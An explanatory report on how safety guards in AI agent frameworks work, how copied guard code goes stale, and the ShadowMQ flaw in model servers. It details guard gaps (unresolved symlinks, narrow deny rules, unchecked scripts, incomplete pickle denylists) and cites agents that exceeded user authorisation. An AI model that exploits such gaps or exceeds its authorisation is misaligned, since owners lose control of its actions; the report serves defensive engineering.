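# How Safety Guard Code Spreads Across Open-Source AI Agent Frameworks and Goes Stale

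## What guard code is, and what it takes for it to work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and other software carries them out. A guard is code or text meant to block or limit actions that could do harm, or to hold them for approval. Examples include a list of forbidden commands and a prompt that asks the user before the agent deletes a file. Many guards are only a few lines long, and anyone can reuse guards from open-source projects. A developer can fork a whole project (copy it and develop the copy separately), paste one function out of it, or adapt the idea. This usually produces a clone, a piece of code identical or very similar to another.

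A copied guard has the same code as the original, but the original also depended on things outside the code, such as the operating system, the database, the model that proposed the actions and the attacker its author had in mind. The copy becomes a stale guard if one of these changes, or if someone finds a flaw in the guard and nobody fixes the copy. A stale guard still runs and still looks like protection. No published study appears to have directly measured how often guards go stale in agent software, so the evidence has to come from research on copied code in general and from separate work on agents and their guards.

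### One action, from the model to the machine

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to run a project's tests. The model cannot run them itself, so it produces text, usually a structured tool call that names a tool (`shell`) and gives an argument (`npm test`). An agent framework parses the call, finds the matching tool, starts a process on the machine and returns the output to the model, which then picks its next action. A framework is reusable software for building or running agents. The term covers programming libraries, as well as open-source coding agents and tool servers that other projects build on. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, calls the part that runs the model a "harness" and defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

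Guards sit along this path. In the production agent that *From Translation to Superset* (2026) describes, every tool call goes through three stages. A policy engine checks the call against written rules. Then the user, or a "guardian" component in the user's place, approves or rejects it. A call that passes both stages runs inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections the process can reach. Our test command might match a rule that allows it, need no approval, and run with the network switched off.

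Some agents have far less guard code. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines in the corpus of Barbaste and colleagues, runs every action through a single shell call. Apart from an optional confirmation mode, its only limits are on steps, cost, time and repeated formatting errors.

The information available to a guard depends on where it runs. A guard that runs where the framework dispatches tool calls has only the action the model declared. *Kairos* (2026) criticizes this placement and instead puts the monitor at the boundary of an isolated environment, where every incoming and outgoing event must pass through it, regardless of which tool produced the event. For a call such as "read order 12", the declared action and the real effect are nearly the same. The effect of a shell command is harder to infer. According to *Tether* (2026), earlier monitors assume structured calls with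 known meanings, but a shell command has no fixed meaning. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration tells it to run.

### The kinds of guard

The plainest guard compares a command with a list. An allowlist names the commands that may run, and a denylist names those that may not. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a small rule language for both. In the syntax that Barbaste and colleagues document, one rule of each sort looks like this:

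```
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "status"], decision = "allow")
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "push"], decision = "forbidden")
```

Projects put different amounts of effort into denylists of dangerous commands. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, refuses commands that match any of twelve patterns, even when the user has switched approvals off, and flags commands that match 47 other patterns as dangerous. OpenCode, a comparably large project, has no such list.

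Limits on file paths confine the agent to certain folders. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) contains a check of this shape for agents that may write only in assigned places. It first reduces the path to a standard form and then compares the beginning with the permitted prefixes:

```
p = normalize(path)
if not p.startswith("/work/"): refuse(p)
```

For databases, the usual guard is a read-only mode. Agents often reach a database through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. The server can open a read-only transaction before it passes on the model's query, so that the database itself rejects changes:

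```
BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY;
SELECT name FROM patients WHERE id = 12;
```

*AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework, gives a medical example of the same idea, a diagnostic agent that can retrieve health records but cannot alter them or issue prescriptions. The guard in the two lines above works only if the server controls the transaction from start to finish and "read only" means the same thing in the database as it does to the owner.

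An approval prompt hands the decision to a person:

```
The agent wants to run: npm test
Allow once / Always allow / Refuse
```

Since its first version, the protocol's specification has recommended that a human always be able to deny a tool call (Model Context Protocol, 2024), and the July 2026 version keeps this recommendation (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Because the wording is "SHOULD", which is weaker than "MUST" in a specification, developers of MCP servers cannot count on the client to ask the user for approval.

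Sandboxes work one level lower. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates two settings in Codex, one for what a command is technically able to do and one for when the agent has to stop and ask:

```
sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"
approval_policy = "on-request"
```

A sandbox differs from a command list in what enforces it. According to a University of Vermont guide to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent's own process evaluates permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox on shell commands and everything they start. That makes a sandbox much harder to get around, but also dependent on the system it runs on. Codex uses different mechanisms on macOS, Linux and Windows, and its Linux sandbox may fail inside a container that blocks the kernel features it needs. Five of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined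 have no built-in sandbox. Pi is one of them, and its documentation says this is because a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary."

A classifier is a model that judges the action before it runs:

```
verdict = judge(user_messages, proposed_action)
if verdict == "block": refuse(proposed_action)
```

Claude Code's "auto mode" works roughly this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. The first covers tools that cannot change anything and tools the user has already allowed, and the second covers edits inside the project folder. Both run without review. Shell commands, web requests and all other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action.

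Finally there are rules written for the model, in a file that it reads at the start of its work. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, gives two that look alike:

```
Never run npm publish.
Never put customer secrets in logs.
```

Claude Code can enforce the first of these with a deny rule, but the other depends on the model's judgement of what counts as a secret. Of the security rules that Yan's method retrieved from 481 public instruction files, only about 4 to 16% had a matching built-in control.

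### A definition of validity

"Does the guard work?" has no answer until one says where and against what. A working definition makes those terms explicit. A check *c* is valid in environment *E* for permitted effects *P* if

> Every action *a* that can occur passes through *c*, and *c* allows *a* only if effect(*a*, *E*) is in *P*.

*E* is the setting, meaning the operating system, file layout, database and installed tools. *P* is the set of outcomes the owner will accept. The check runs before the action does, so it can examine *a*, which is a piece of text or a structured call, but not effect(*a*, *E*), where the harm lies. Every guard therefore relies on a prediction of what an action will do, and the accuracy of that prediction is limited by how well the guard's author knows *E*.

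The requirement that every action pass through the check is much older than agents. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) traces it to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation and to Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor, which must be invoked on every access, protected from tampering, and small enough to verify. This requirement is also the easiest for a developer to break by changing code elsewhere in the program, since adding a new tool is enough.

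Copying moves *c* to a new *E*, a new *P* and a new set of actions. A guard's validity conditions are the facts about the setting, the model and the attacker that must hold for it to do its job, and they rarely accompany the code. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' tool calls, is unusual in listing them. Its core has machine-checked proofs, but the application must still describe each tool's effects and classify its data sources correctly, and protect the path from the check to the tool. If a trusted directory returns a wrong address, the monitor will correctly apply its rule to that wrong address. Proofs about the core also can't make up for a rule missing from the policy.

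Which actions "can occur" depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they control and what the guard is supposed to prevent. An agent under prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a web page or file redirect it, may take different actions from an agent that only makes mistakes, because an attacker is searching for actions that the guard's author overlooked. A denylist that is adequate for mistakes can be nearly worthless against an attacker. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a deny rule on a shell command covers the form in which the model usually writes that command and is not a security boundary around the program. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found six that define no threat model, so anyone who reuses code from those six has to guess what it was meant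 to prevent.

Under this definition, a check that refuses everything is valid, since it never allows a forbidden effect. This is deliberate because usefulness is a separate property, and moving code to another framework can affect validity and usefulness differently.

### A path check changes operating system

Two developers on Linux each write a guard for an agent's file tool. One guard allows only paths that begin with `/work/`. The other blocks only paths that begin with `/etc/`, where Linux keeps system settings. In this example, each guard is valid in the project it was written for.

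If a developer copies both guards unchanged into an agent on Windows, where a typical path is `C:\work\notes.txt`, the allowlist blocks every file because no path begins with `/work/`. It remains valid, but the agent can't do any work, so somebody will notice within minutes. The denylist blocks nothing, which makes it invalid if the owner's *P* still excludes changes to system settings. The user has no sign of this because the agent runs normally. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code avoids the problem by converting Windows paths to the Linux style before comparing them.

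On macOS the fault is harder to see because `/etc` exists, but as a link to `/private/etc`. Each file inside therefore has two paths, and a denylist that compares path names can block one and miss the other. Claude Code had the same kind of flaw. Before version 2.1.268, a deny rule written through a linked folder did not apply to the folder's real location. The fix made the rule cover both.

*P* can also change. Letting the agent write anywhere in the project folder can be unsafe if the folder holds files that control the agent or other programs. Codex therefore keeps the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only even inside a writable folder, according to OpenAI. A simpler path check copied from a project without such files would probably lack that exception.

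A check can lose coverage even when its code is unchanged and still correct. Claude Code applies its file rules to its built-in file tools and to shell commands that it recognises as file operations. It does not apply them to a script that opens files on its own, and Anthropic points users to the sandbox for that case. If a small framework copies only the path check and adds a shell tool six months later, commands run through that tool can access files without going through the check.

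### When "every" becomes a rate

Requiring a guard that depends on a model to be right about every action is too strict, so two error rates replace that requirement. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the guard allows, Pr(*c*(*a*) = allow | effect(*a*, *E*) not in *P*). The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks, Pr(*c*(*a*) = block | effect(*a*, *E*) in *P*). Both rates must be stated for a specific source of *a*, meaning the actions or text that a particular model produces in a particular kind of use.

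Auto mode shows how much that source matters. Anthropic measured its classifier's false-alarm rate at 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The miss rate was 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, and about three times as high, 17%, on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The 17% is uncertain, since about nine misses in 52 cases fit a true rate from 9% to 30%. A project that adopted the classifier's prompt could not assume it would get the same error rates.

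Approval prompts need the same treatment, because people are not deterministic checks either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. The size of the gap deserves some caution, because Anthropic sells the product that did better and the testers were not working on their own code. The trend within sessions is more useful here, with refusals falling from about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. If that decline holds for ordinary users, the same approval code is a much weaker guard when copied into a framework that shows prompts ten times as often.

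### Guards in 157 open-source projects

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, published in September 2026, provides the broadest count of guards in practice. It covers 157 open-source agent projects. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for phrases such as "AI agent" and "coding agent", added curated lists and related repositories, and kept projects with at least 100 stars as of May 2026. Each project had to call a language model, contain a program or package that a user could run, and give the model at least one way to act, such as a shell, file editing or a browser. Software engineering agents and coding assistants make up 46% of the sample. The sample excludes small prototypes and closed commercial products.

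Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, configuration and tests, wrote cards describing the behaviour they saw, and grouped the cards into labels. Every label had to be based on something visible in the repository. Language models helped find candidate material, which people then checked. Because the categories changed during the reading, the team did not calculate inter-rater agreement and settled disputes by discussion. Readers therefore cannot tell how much a second team's counts would differ.

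The table gives the main safeguards among the projects that expose the corresponding kind of action.

| What the agent can reach | Projects | Safeguard present |
|---|---|---|
| Command execution | 148 | Approval or authorisation: 137 (92.6%) |
| | | Sandbox or other isolation: 103 (69.6%) |
| | | Permission or policy rules: 98 (66.2%) |
| Files and workspace | 153 | Sandbox or other isolation: 107 (69.9%) |
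| | | Permission or policy rules: 101 (66.0%) |
| Plugins and MCP servers | 144 | Explicit registration or configuration: 105 (72.9%) |
| Browser sessions | 119 | Limits on sites and browser data: 87 (73.1%) |

Guards are close to universal if approval of any sort counts, and about three in ten projects that let a model run commands show no isolation for them. Dai and colleagues counted projects that contain some *c* but did not test whether any *c* is valid. A sandbox setting in the repository was enough for the label, whether or not the sandbox works or users turn it on. The researchers state this limit explicitly and also warn that their risk scenarios are candidates for review, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

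In 152 of the 157 projects studied (96.8%), the model has several ways to reach similar authority. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, offers a command line, a shell, file tools, a browser, web access and MCP servers. The study classifies this as "inconsistent control", but it counted projects with overlapping routes, whether or not those routes were guarded, and a project in the 152 may well guard all of them. Still, in nearly all popular agents, checking the guard on one route isn't enough, and someone who copies that guard has to find out what protected the other routes.

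Tests are one way to find out whether a guard works. Ordinary tests appear in 137 projects (87.3%), and tests with some security purpose appear in 95 (60.5%). The second figure seems slightly at odds with the paper's summary that tests rarely target boundaries, though a project needs very little security testing to count. Only 8 projects (5.1%) test the agent with hostile input, so anyone who copies a guard from the other 149 has no such test to copy with it.

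## What research on copied code has found

A developer who copies a guard usually gets the code without its tests, its history or the reasons behind it. Software engineers have studied copied code since the 1990s, mostly in business systems, open-source libraries and answers on programming websites. They have measured how often copies of ordinary code miss fixes, and how much harm this causes.

### Four types of clone

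Researchers sort clones by how far the copies differ. Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2016), in *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults*, give the standard definitions of types 1 to 3. Type 4 is the usual name for code that does the same job in a different way. Here is a small path check in each form:

```
# Original
def may_write(path):
    p = normalize(path)
    return p.startswith("/work/")

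# Type 1, exact: only spacing and comments differ
def may_write(path):
    p = normalize(path)      # standard form

    return p.startswith("/work/")

# Type 2, renamed
def allowed(target):
    t = normalize(target)
    return t.startswith("/work/")

# Type 3, edited: one statement added
def may_write(path):
    p = normalize(path)
    p = resolve_links(p)
    return p.startswith("/work/")

# Type 4, same function in different code
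def may_write(path):
    return Path("/work") in Path(normalize(path)).parents
```

The type 3 version resolves links before it compares the path, so it checks the file's real location. If a developer adds that line to one copy after a bug report and leaves the others alone, an exact pair becomes a type 3 pair. Researchers who look for missed repairs therefore concentrate on this type. Type 4 similarity is the weakest evidence of copying, since two developers can easily write the same check without seeing each other's code.

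### How a copy becomes a liability

On 11 March 2014, somebody answered a question on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with a method copied from Hadoop, a widely used system for processing large data sets. On 21 November that year, Hadoop's developers added a line to the original method to release memory it no longer needed. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues, 2018) reports that on 6 May 2018 the answer still contained the old code, although a comment below it recommended adding the missing line.

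This could happen without anyone making a mistake, because Hadoop's developers had no list of where their code had been copied, and the person who posted the answer had no reason to follow Hadoop's bug tracker. According to *SOTorrent* (2018), which describes a data set of Stack Overflow's edit history, the site has no version control or bug tracking for snippets, so users can only raise problems in comments or further answers. A function pasted from one repository into another has much the same problem. Version control records who added the lines and when, but not where they came from unless the developer writes it down. A flaw found in the original therefore stays in the copy until someone finds it there too.

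The delay has a name here, fix lag:

> fix lag = date of the repair in the copy − starting date

Lag can be measured from the day the flaw became known or from the day of the upstream fix, and a figure means little without its starting date. The lag for the Hadoop answer, measured from the upstream fix, was almost three and a half years by May 2018 and still growing. For a copy that nobody has repaired, the time so far is only a lower bound. An average over repaired copies alone will be too low because it leaves out the worst cases.

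Some code is already out of date when someone copies it. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues list ten examples with dates, and in three of them the upstream developers had changed or deleted the code before it appeared on Stack Overflow. The time at risk for these copies starts when the code is copied, not when the original is fixed.

Another Hadoop function, which turns a file size into readable text, had a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of parallel tasks. Hadoop's developers rewrote the function on 5 February 2013, but the flawed version, on Stack Overflow since 2009, was still there in October 2017. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues also found it in two popular projects, the machine-learning library deeplearning4j and the data warehouse Apache Hive. They could not establish how it had got there, and reported it to both projects. Hive's developers deleted the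 function after finding that nothing in their project used it. The deeplearning4j developers wrote their own fix because they worried that copying Hadoop's would cause a licensing conflict. Licensing concerns may therefore keep a project from copying an upstream fix even after its developers learn of the flaw.

### How many copies are out of date

These cases came from a much larger search, in which Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues compared 72,365 Java snippets from accepted answers, each at least ten lines long, with 111 open-source projects. Two detection tools flagged 2,289 pairs as similar, and the researchers classified them by hand. Of these pairs, 1,495 were boilerplate, mostly the standard method for testing whether two objects are equal, and another 226 were not clones. The researchers counted a snippet as copied from a project only if they found evidence, usually a remark in the answer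 that its author had borrowed or modified a particular file. Only 153 copies remained after they merged duplicates, which is a good reason not to treat similar code as copied code.

Of the 153 copies, 100 (about two-thirds) no longer matched the current version of the project. Of these, 64 had missed an enhancement, 15 contained deprecated code, and 10 (about 7% of all the copies) had a bug that the project had since fixed. The rest of the outdated copies differed in style, structure or data format. The researchers searched some 130,000 GitHub projects for the 100 outdated snippets and found 47 exact matches, 12 of them buggy. They concluded that outdated snippets do little damage overall.

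Few of these snippets get repaired at the source, partly because many problems go unreported. Of 57 developers who told Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues that they had run into problems with Stack Overflow code, 36 had never reported them on the site. *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Oliveto, 2017) also found that about 19% of answerers who had heard that their code was outdated rarely or never fixed it. These answerers were among the site's most highly rated contributors, so the figure for ordinary users may well be higher.

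In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) looked for security flaws in 72,483 snippets from answers that files on GitHub linked to. They grouped identical snippets and read one from each of the 2,056 groups. They judged 99 snippets vulnerable, but their most common label was "bad coding practices", which covers careless code that an attacker can't necessarily exploit. The three reviewers' agreement before discussion was low (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so another team could easily have arrived at a different count.

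According to the paper's abstract, 2,859 GitHub projects reused the vulnerable snippets. In the body of the paper, 2,859 is the number of links from GitHub files to the 69 answers that contained the snippets, and a file can link to an answer without including its vulnerable code. The team searched the files for characteristic fragments of the code and found 287 files that appeared to contain it. Of these, 253 (88%) still had the flaw.

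Verdi and colleagues then sent 174 reports to the projects and got 15 replies, none of which disputed the flaws. Two developers fixed their code, while eight left it unchanged, arguing that it would never be exposed online. Verdi and colleagues call this a dangerous assumption. It is quite possibly true in those eight projects, but the decision to keep the code depends on it, and the next person to copy the file probably won't know that.

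All these percentages describe the code at the time the data was collected. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six studies of Stack Overflow code with newer data and got significantly different results for four of them. One of their examples is an answer from January 2013 with three weaknesses. Nobody had edited it by December 2018, so the original study correctly classed it as never improved, but an edit in July 2020 removed two of the weaknesses. A developer who copied the answer in 2019 would still have all three unless they had since updated their copy.

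The share of Python questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%, but the number of C and C++ snippets with weaknesses rose from 11,748 to 30,254, and the share of these that nobody had ever revised rose from 69% to 81%. The largest change was in the precision of DICOS, a tool that flags insecure snippets. It fell from 91% to 11%, meaning that almost nine in ten of the tool's warnings on the newer data were false.

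Jallow and Bugiel attribute the fall to changes in the snippets, but the tool may also be part of the explanation. When they ran the published version on the original data, it flagged 26,550 posts, more than twice the 12,458 that its developers had reported. For the C and C++ study, they had to rebuild the method and used a newer code analyser. The replications are good evidence that such findings are unstable, but weaker evidence of what causes the instability.

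### When copies in one project drift apart

On Stack Overflow, the original and the copy usually have different owners, but copies also diverge inside companies, where the same developers can change both. Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2017) examined four commercial systems and one open-source system in *Do Code Clones Matter?*, which first appeared in 2009. They showed the systems' developers groups of clones that differed from one another and asked whether each difference was deliberate and, if not, whether it was a fault.

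Juergens and colleagues found 1,427 groups of clones, 724 of which contained differences. The code's developers said most of these were deliberate or could not be sure. In 203 groups the differences were unintended, and 107 of those groups contained a fault. In one pair of cloned functions, one checked that a list existed before using it and the other lacked the check, which could crash the program. The researchers put 17 of the faults in the most serious category, potential crashes and lost data, and 46 in the category of faults that users would never notice.

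These numbers work out to one fault for every two unintended differences, or one for every seven differences of any kind. Comparing the systems is more useful. The Cobol system had by far the smallest share of unintended differences, and its maintainers told the researchers that they routinely searched for duplicates when they changed code.

Wagner and colleagues found a similar pattern in three Java systems at a German engineering company. They counted only documented faults and found them in 10 of 107 groups of type 3 clones (9%). (The paper gives 17%, which matches 10 of the 58 groups of any type that had a fault.) Seven of the ten were in one system, whose team did not look for copies when fixing bugs. Another team had a tool that warned of duplicates, and the third discussed the consequences of changes before making them. These two teams changed all copies together about 90% of the time,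 compared with 58% for the first team. Three teams are too few to prove that awareness made the difference, especially since the first team also released new versions three times as often, but the Cobol maintainers' habit fits the same explanation.

Many code clones disappear before they can cause trouble. In *An Empirical Study of Code Clone Genealogies*, Kim, Sazawal and colleagues (2005) followed families of clones through the version histories of two Java projects. Of the families that disappeared, 54 to 72% did so within an average of eight check-ins, out of more than 160. Developers had at some point made the same change to every copy in 27 to 38% of all families. Clones that survived longer were more likely to have been changed together in this way and to be hard to merge into one shared function.

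### The case for copying

Kapser and Godfrey (2008), in *"Cloning considered harmful" considered harmful*, argue that duplicating code is often good engineering, although textbooks usually treat it as a defect. In one of their examples, a developer copied a Linux driver for disk controllers and adapted it for Atari hardware, and the Atari version later became the basis for a Sun version. Changing one shared driver would have meant testing it again on old machines that few people had, while a copy could not break anything that already worked. The developers also noted in each new file which file it was copied from, so anyone can retrace the chain.

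In two open-source programs, the Apache web server and the Gnumeric spreadsheet, Kapser and Godfrey judged that as many as 71% of the clones helped maintenance, though other experienced developers might be stricter. They acknowledge that a developer has to repair every copy, may not know where the copies are, and may find that the fix doesn't fit the code around them. Godfrey and Kapser (2021), in *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!*, recommend judging each clone by the developer's intent, the likely risk and the plan for reducing it.

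An agent developer can have equally good reasons to copy code. Copying a three-line path check avoids a dependency on an entire framework and lets the developer adapt the check to another operating system without waiting for upstream maintainers.

Some research has found little connection between copied code and faults. Wagner and colleagues cite research on three open-source systems in which only 1 to 4% of the inconsistent changes to clones introduced faults, and other work in which most bugs had no significant connection with clones. Alghamdi, Clinch and colleagues (2023), in *Novice Programmers Strategies for Online Resource Use*, cite a study of 1,244 open-source projects in which code reuse predicted neither the presence nor the absence of vulnerabilities. However, "code reuse" can include calling a library that gets regular updates, which a pasted function does not get. By contrast,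 Alghamdi and colleagues also cite a study of 1,496 Android apps in which 377 had code in common with Stack Overflow, and the number of bug fixes in those apps rose after the code was added.

These findings can be reconciled. Reuse can spread some vulnerabilities, but it can also prevent others, because reused code is often better tested than what a developer would have written instead. The average effect can therefore be close to zero, but that does not reduce the risk to a project that has copied code with a known flaw.

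### What carries over to guards

Copied code can miss a fix made to the original regardless of what the code does, so the same should be true of guards. Copies of guards in separate projects resemble Stack Overflow snippets more than the clones Juergens and Wagner studied, because no single team owns all the copies. The numbers from these studies are much less applicable to guards. A rate for Java examples in 2016 is not an estimate for guards in agents, and nearly all this research predates coding agents, which now do some of the copying.

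The larger difference lies in what it means for the code to be correct. Take a sorting function. Its specification is short:

> For every list *x*, sort(*x*) contains the same elements as *x*, in ascending order.

Whether a sorting function is correct doesn't depend on the operating system, the user or the reason for sorting. If it is correct in one project, an exact copy is correct in another, provided the language works the same way there. But a guard's validity depends on its surroundings, so even a guard without bugs can be invalid in another project. No upstream fix will arrive in that case, because there is nothing to fix in the original. The fix lag then has to be measured from the day the surroundings changed, which for a copied guard may be the day it was copied.

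This makes the usual test for an outdated copy less reliable for guards. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues compared each snippet with the latest version of its source, which is reasonable for a function that formats file sizes. But the Linux path check that blocks nothing on Windows may be identical to the newest upstream version. If a copy differs, somebody may have adapted it properly, and overwriting it with the upstream code would then make it worse.

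Conventions that work well for ordinary code can also miss copied guards or important differences between them. Juergens and colleagues ignored differences in constants, so two functions with different values would still match. In a path check, the constant determines which paths are allowed, so a copy with `"/"` in place of `"/work/"` would match the original but permit writing anywhere. Juergens and colleagues also set a minimum length of ten statements for most of the systems, while the original check at the start of this section has two in its body.

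Guards also fail without obvious symptoms, which makes their faults hard to count. Wagner and colleagues counted faults that people had noticed and documented, so their count could miss a guard that had been broken for years. Low fault rates from bug trackers are therefore weak evidence that copied guards are safe.

Cryptographic code may be the closest comparison to guard code in this literature, since a program with weak encryption also runs normally. According to Verdi and colleagues, a study by Fischer and colleagues found Stack Overflow code in 15.4% of 1.3 million Android apps, and 97.9% of the code it analysed contained at least one insecure block. When Jallow and Bugiel repeated earlier studies, the two whose results held up were both about misuse of cryptographic functions in Java. Jallow and Bugiel suggest this is because finding and correcting such errors takes an expert, so ordinary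 comments and edits leave them uncorrected.

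## How agent projects come to share guard code

Copies of ordinary code often miss fixes, as the Hadoop functions on Stack Overflow did. Guards can miss fixes in the same way only if agent developers take them from one another. Developers can do so in several ways, each of which leaves different evidence. The evidence helps maintainers as well as researchers, because a maintainer who can't tell where a guard came from won't know which project's security notices to read.

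### Routes and traces

Forking copies a whole project, including the guard, its tests and the code around it, so at first the guard is about as valid as it was upstream. The Hacker News describes Cursor, a commercial code editor with a built-in agent, as essentially a fork of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. It also reports a warning by the security company Knostic that JavaScript running inside Cursor gets all of the editor's privileges, including full access to files. A fork inherits design decisions like this along with the code, and its developers may then add an agent that the original designers didn't anticipate.

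A fork made with GitHub's fork function keeps the commit history and a link to the parent project, but if someone downloads the files and uploads them to a new repository, that repository has neither.

A developer who needs only one part can copy a single file and edit it. The only record of the copying is then whatever the developer writes down, often in a comment at the top of the file. SGLang and vLLM are both programs that run language models on servers, and according to the security company Oligo Security, one SGLang file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". The Linux driver developers whom Kapser and Godfrey studied left similar notes. A comment like this identifies the source but not the version or the changes, so a later reader has to work out which fixes the copy contains.

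Some projects publish code for others to start from, such as the reference database servers for the Model Context Protocol. Installers can also copy code into projects. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* presents Rel(AI)Build, a tool that places a script called `security-scan.js` in each project where a developer installs it, then sets Claude Code or Cursor to run the script before shell commands. The script checks commands and file paths against a denylist based on past attacks, and the paper acknowledges that such lists need active maintenance. Every installation therefore creates another copy of a guard that will need updates. Rel(AI)Build also lists installed resources and their origins in a lockfile, which is a better record than a comment.

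Configuration files and written rules are the easiest guards to copy because they often work without changes. If nobody edits the copy, both files have the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing one character gives a different hash. Identical hashes are strong evidence that two long files have a common origin, though it may be a template that both projects used. They are much weaker evidence for files of only two lines.

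Developers can also write similar guards independently, as with type 4 clones. Most lists of dangerous commands, for example, will include the same well-known ones. Pasting a function leaves no trace of copying, so a lack of traces doesn't show whether a guard was copied or reinvented.

Sometimes developers take an idea and write new code for it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes IronClaw as a security-focused reimplementation of OpenClaw, an agent that works as a permanent assistant on the user's machine. In February 2026, 36 of 53 new agent repositories resembled OpenClaw. Unlike OpenClaw, IronClaw has a Rust core and runs its tools in WebAssembly sandboxes. A coding error in one program need not exist in the other, but a mistaken assumption in the shared idea could affect both.

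### ShadowMQ

The best-documented case of copying between AI projects concerns model servers rather than agents. A model server loads a language model, accepts requests over a network and returns the model's output. An agent may depend on one, but the server does not choose or carry out the agent's actions. The copied code also lacked a check on incoming messages and was not itself a guard.

These servers pass messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a convenience function that turns an incoming message back into a Python object using pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading it. The function is safe if only the program's own processes can send messages. If the connection is open to a network and does not check who is sending, anyone who can reach it may be able to run code on the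 server. Oligo's researchers note that documentation rarely warns about such risks.

In 2024 Oligo found this combination in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for its Llama models. Meta replaced pickle with a format based on JSON, which carries data but no instructions. Oligo then searched other model servers and found nearly identical code in five of them. It named the pattern ShadowMQ and published the full account in November 2025. The table combines that account with the status The Hacker News reported the same month.

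| Project | Oligo's specific evidence of copying | Repair by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | None given | October 2024: JSON-based format instead of pickle |
| vLLM | None given | May 2025: new default engine, old engine not fixed |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | None given | May 2025: check that the sender holds a secret key |
| Max Server (Modular) | Logic borrowed from vLLM and SGLang | June 2025: msgpack, a data-only format, instead of pickle |
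| SGLang | File marked "Adapted from vLLM" | Incomplete |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None given | None |

There is good evidence of copying in SGLang and Max Server, but for the other projects Oligo's published account shows only that the code was similar. Oligo uses "root cause" for the unsafe combination of ZeroMQ and pickle, although The Hacker News calls the flaw in Llama Stack the root cause of the others. Oligo's researchers looked at Llama Stack first, but that doesn't show the code originated there. Developers who use the same library can easily choose its most convenient function independently, so independent choice explains the code in TensorRT-LLM about as well as copying does.

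vLLM and TensorRT-LLM fixed the flaw about seven months after Meta did in October 2024, and Max Server fixed it about eight months after. The other teams may not have known about the flaw for part of that time. A fairer starting date for SGLang is May 2025, when Oligo disclosed the flaw in vLLM, the source of SGLang's file. SGLang still had not fixed it six months later, in November.

SGLang's developers could not simply have copied vLLM's repair, because vLLM had moved its users to a newer engine instead of fixing the old one, and the file SGLang adapted did not include the newer engine. Anyone who selects the old engine in a version of vLLM that still contains it gets the flaw back. NVIDIA's repair works only while the key stays secret.

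It is unclear how many servers were at risk. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly belonging to production model servers, but did not report how many ran vulnerable code. The company sells software that detects this kind of attack.

More pickle flaws have been found in SGLang since then. On 12 March 2026, CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, listed the same class of flaw in two of SGLang's network modules and in a script for replaying crash records. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three. In May, CERT/CC described two more unsafe loading routines in *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). There was no patch, and the maintainers had not responded. In July, CERT/CC reported another in *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the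 expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), and again had no patch to recommend.

A further CERT/CC notice, dated 30 July 2026, deals more directly with guard code. By then SGLang filtered incoming pickles with a denylist, but the denylist was incomplete. The maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, but pickle was still the default and no patch was available. CERT/CC does not trace any of these later flaws to vLLM, so they are evidence that a risky practice persisted inside one project, not that copying continued. Nobody appears to have published a fix for Sarathi-Serve since November 2025.

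ShadowMQ shows that developers of AI infrastructure copy whole files between rival projects, and that a condition for safe use can get lost in the copying. It can't show how often this happens to agent guards.

### Duplicates in 10,008 repositories

Configuration files are easier to count than functions because a program can compare whole files exactly. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, published in June 2026, includes a study of 10,008 public GitHub repositories. The single-author paper uses the results to argue for Rel(AI)Build, so the headline figures need careful reading.

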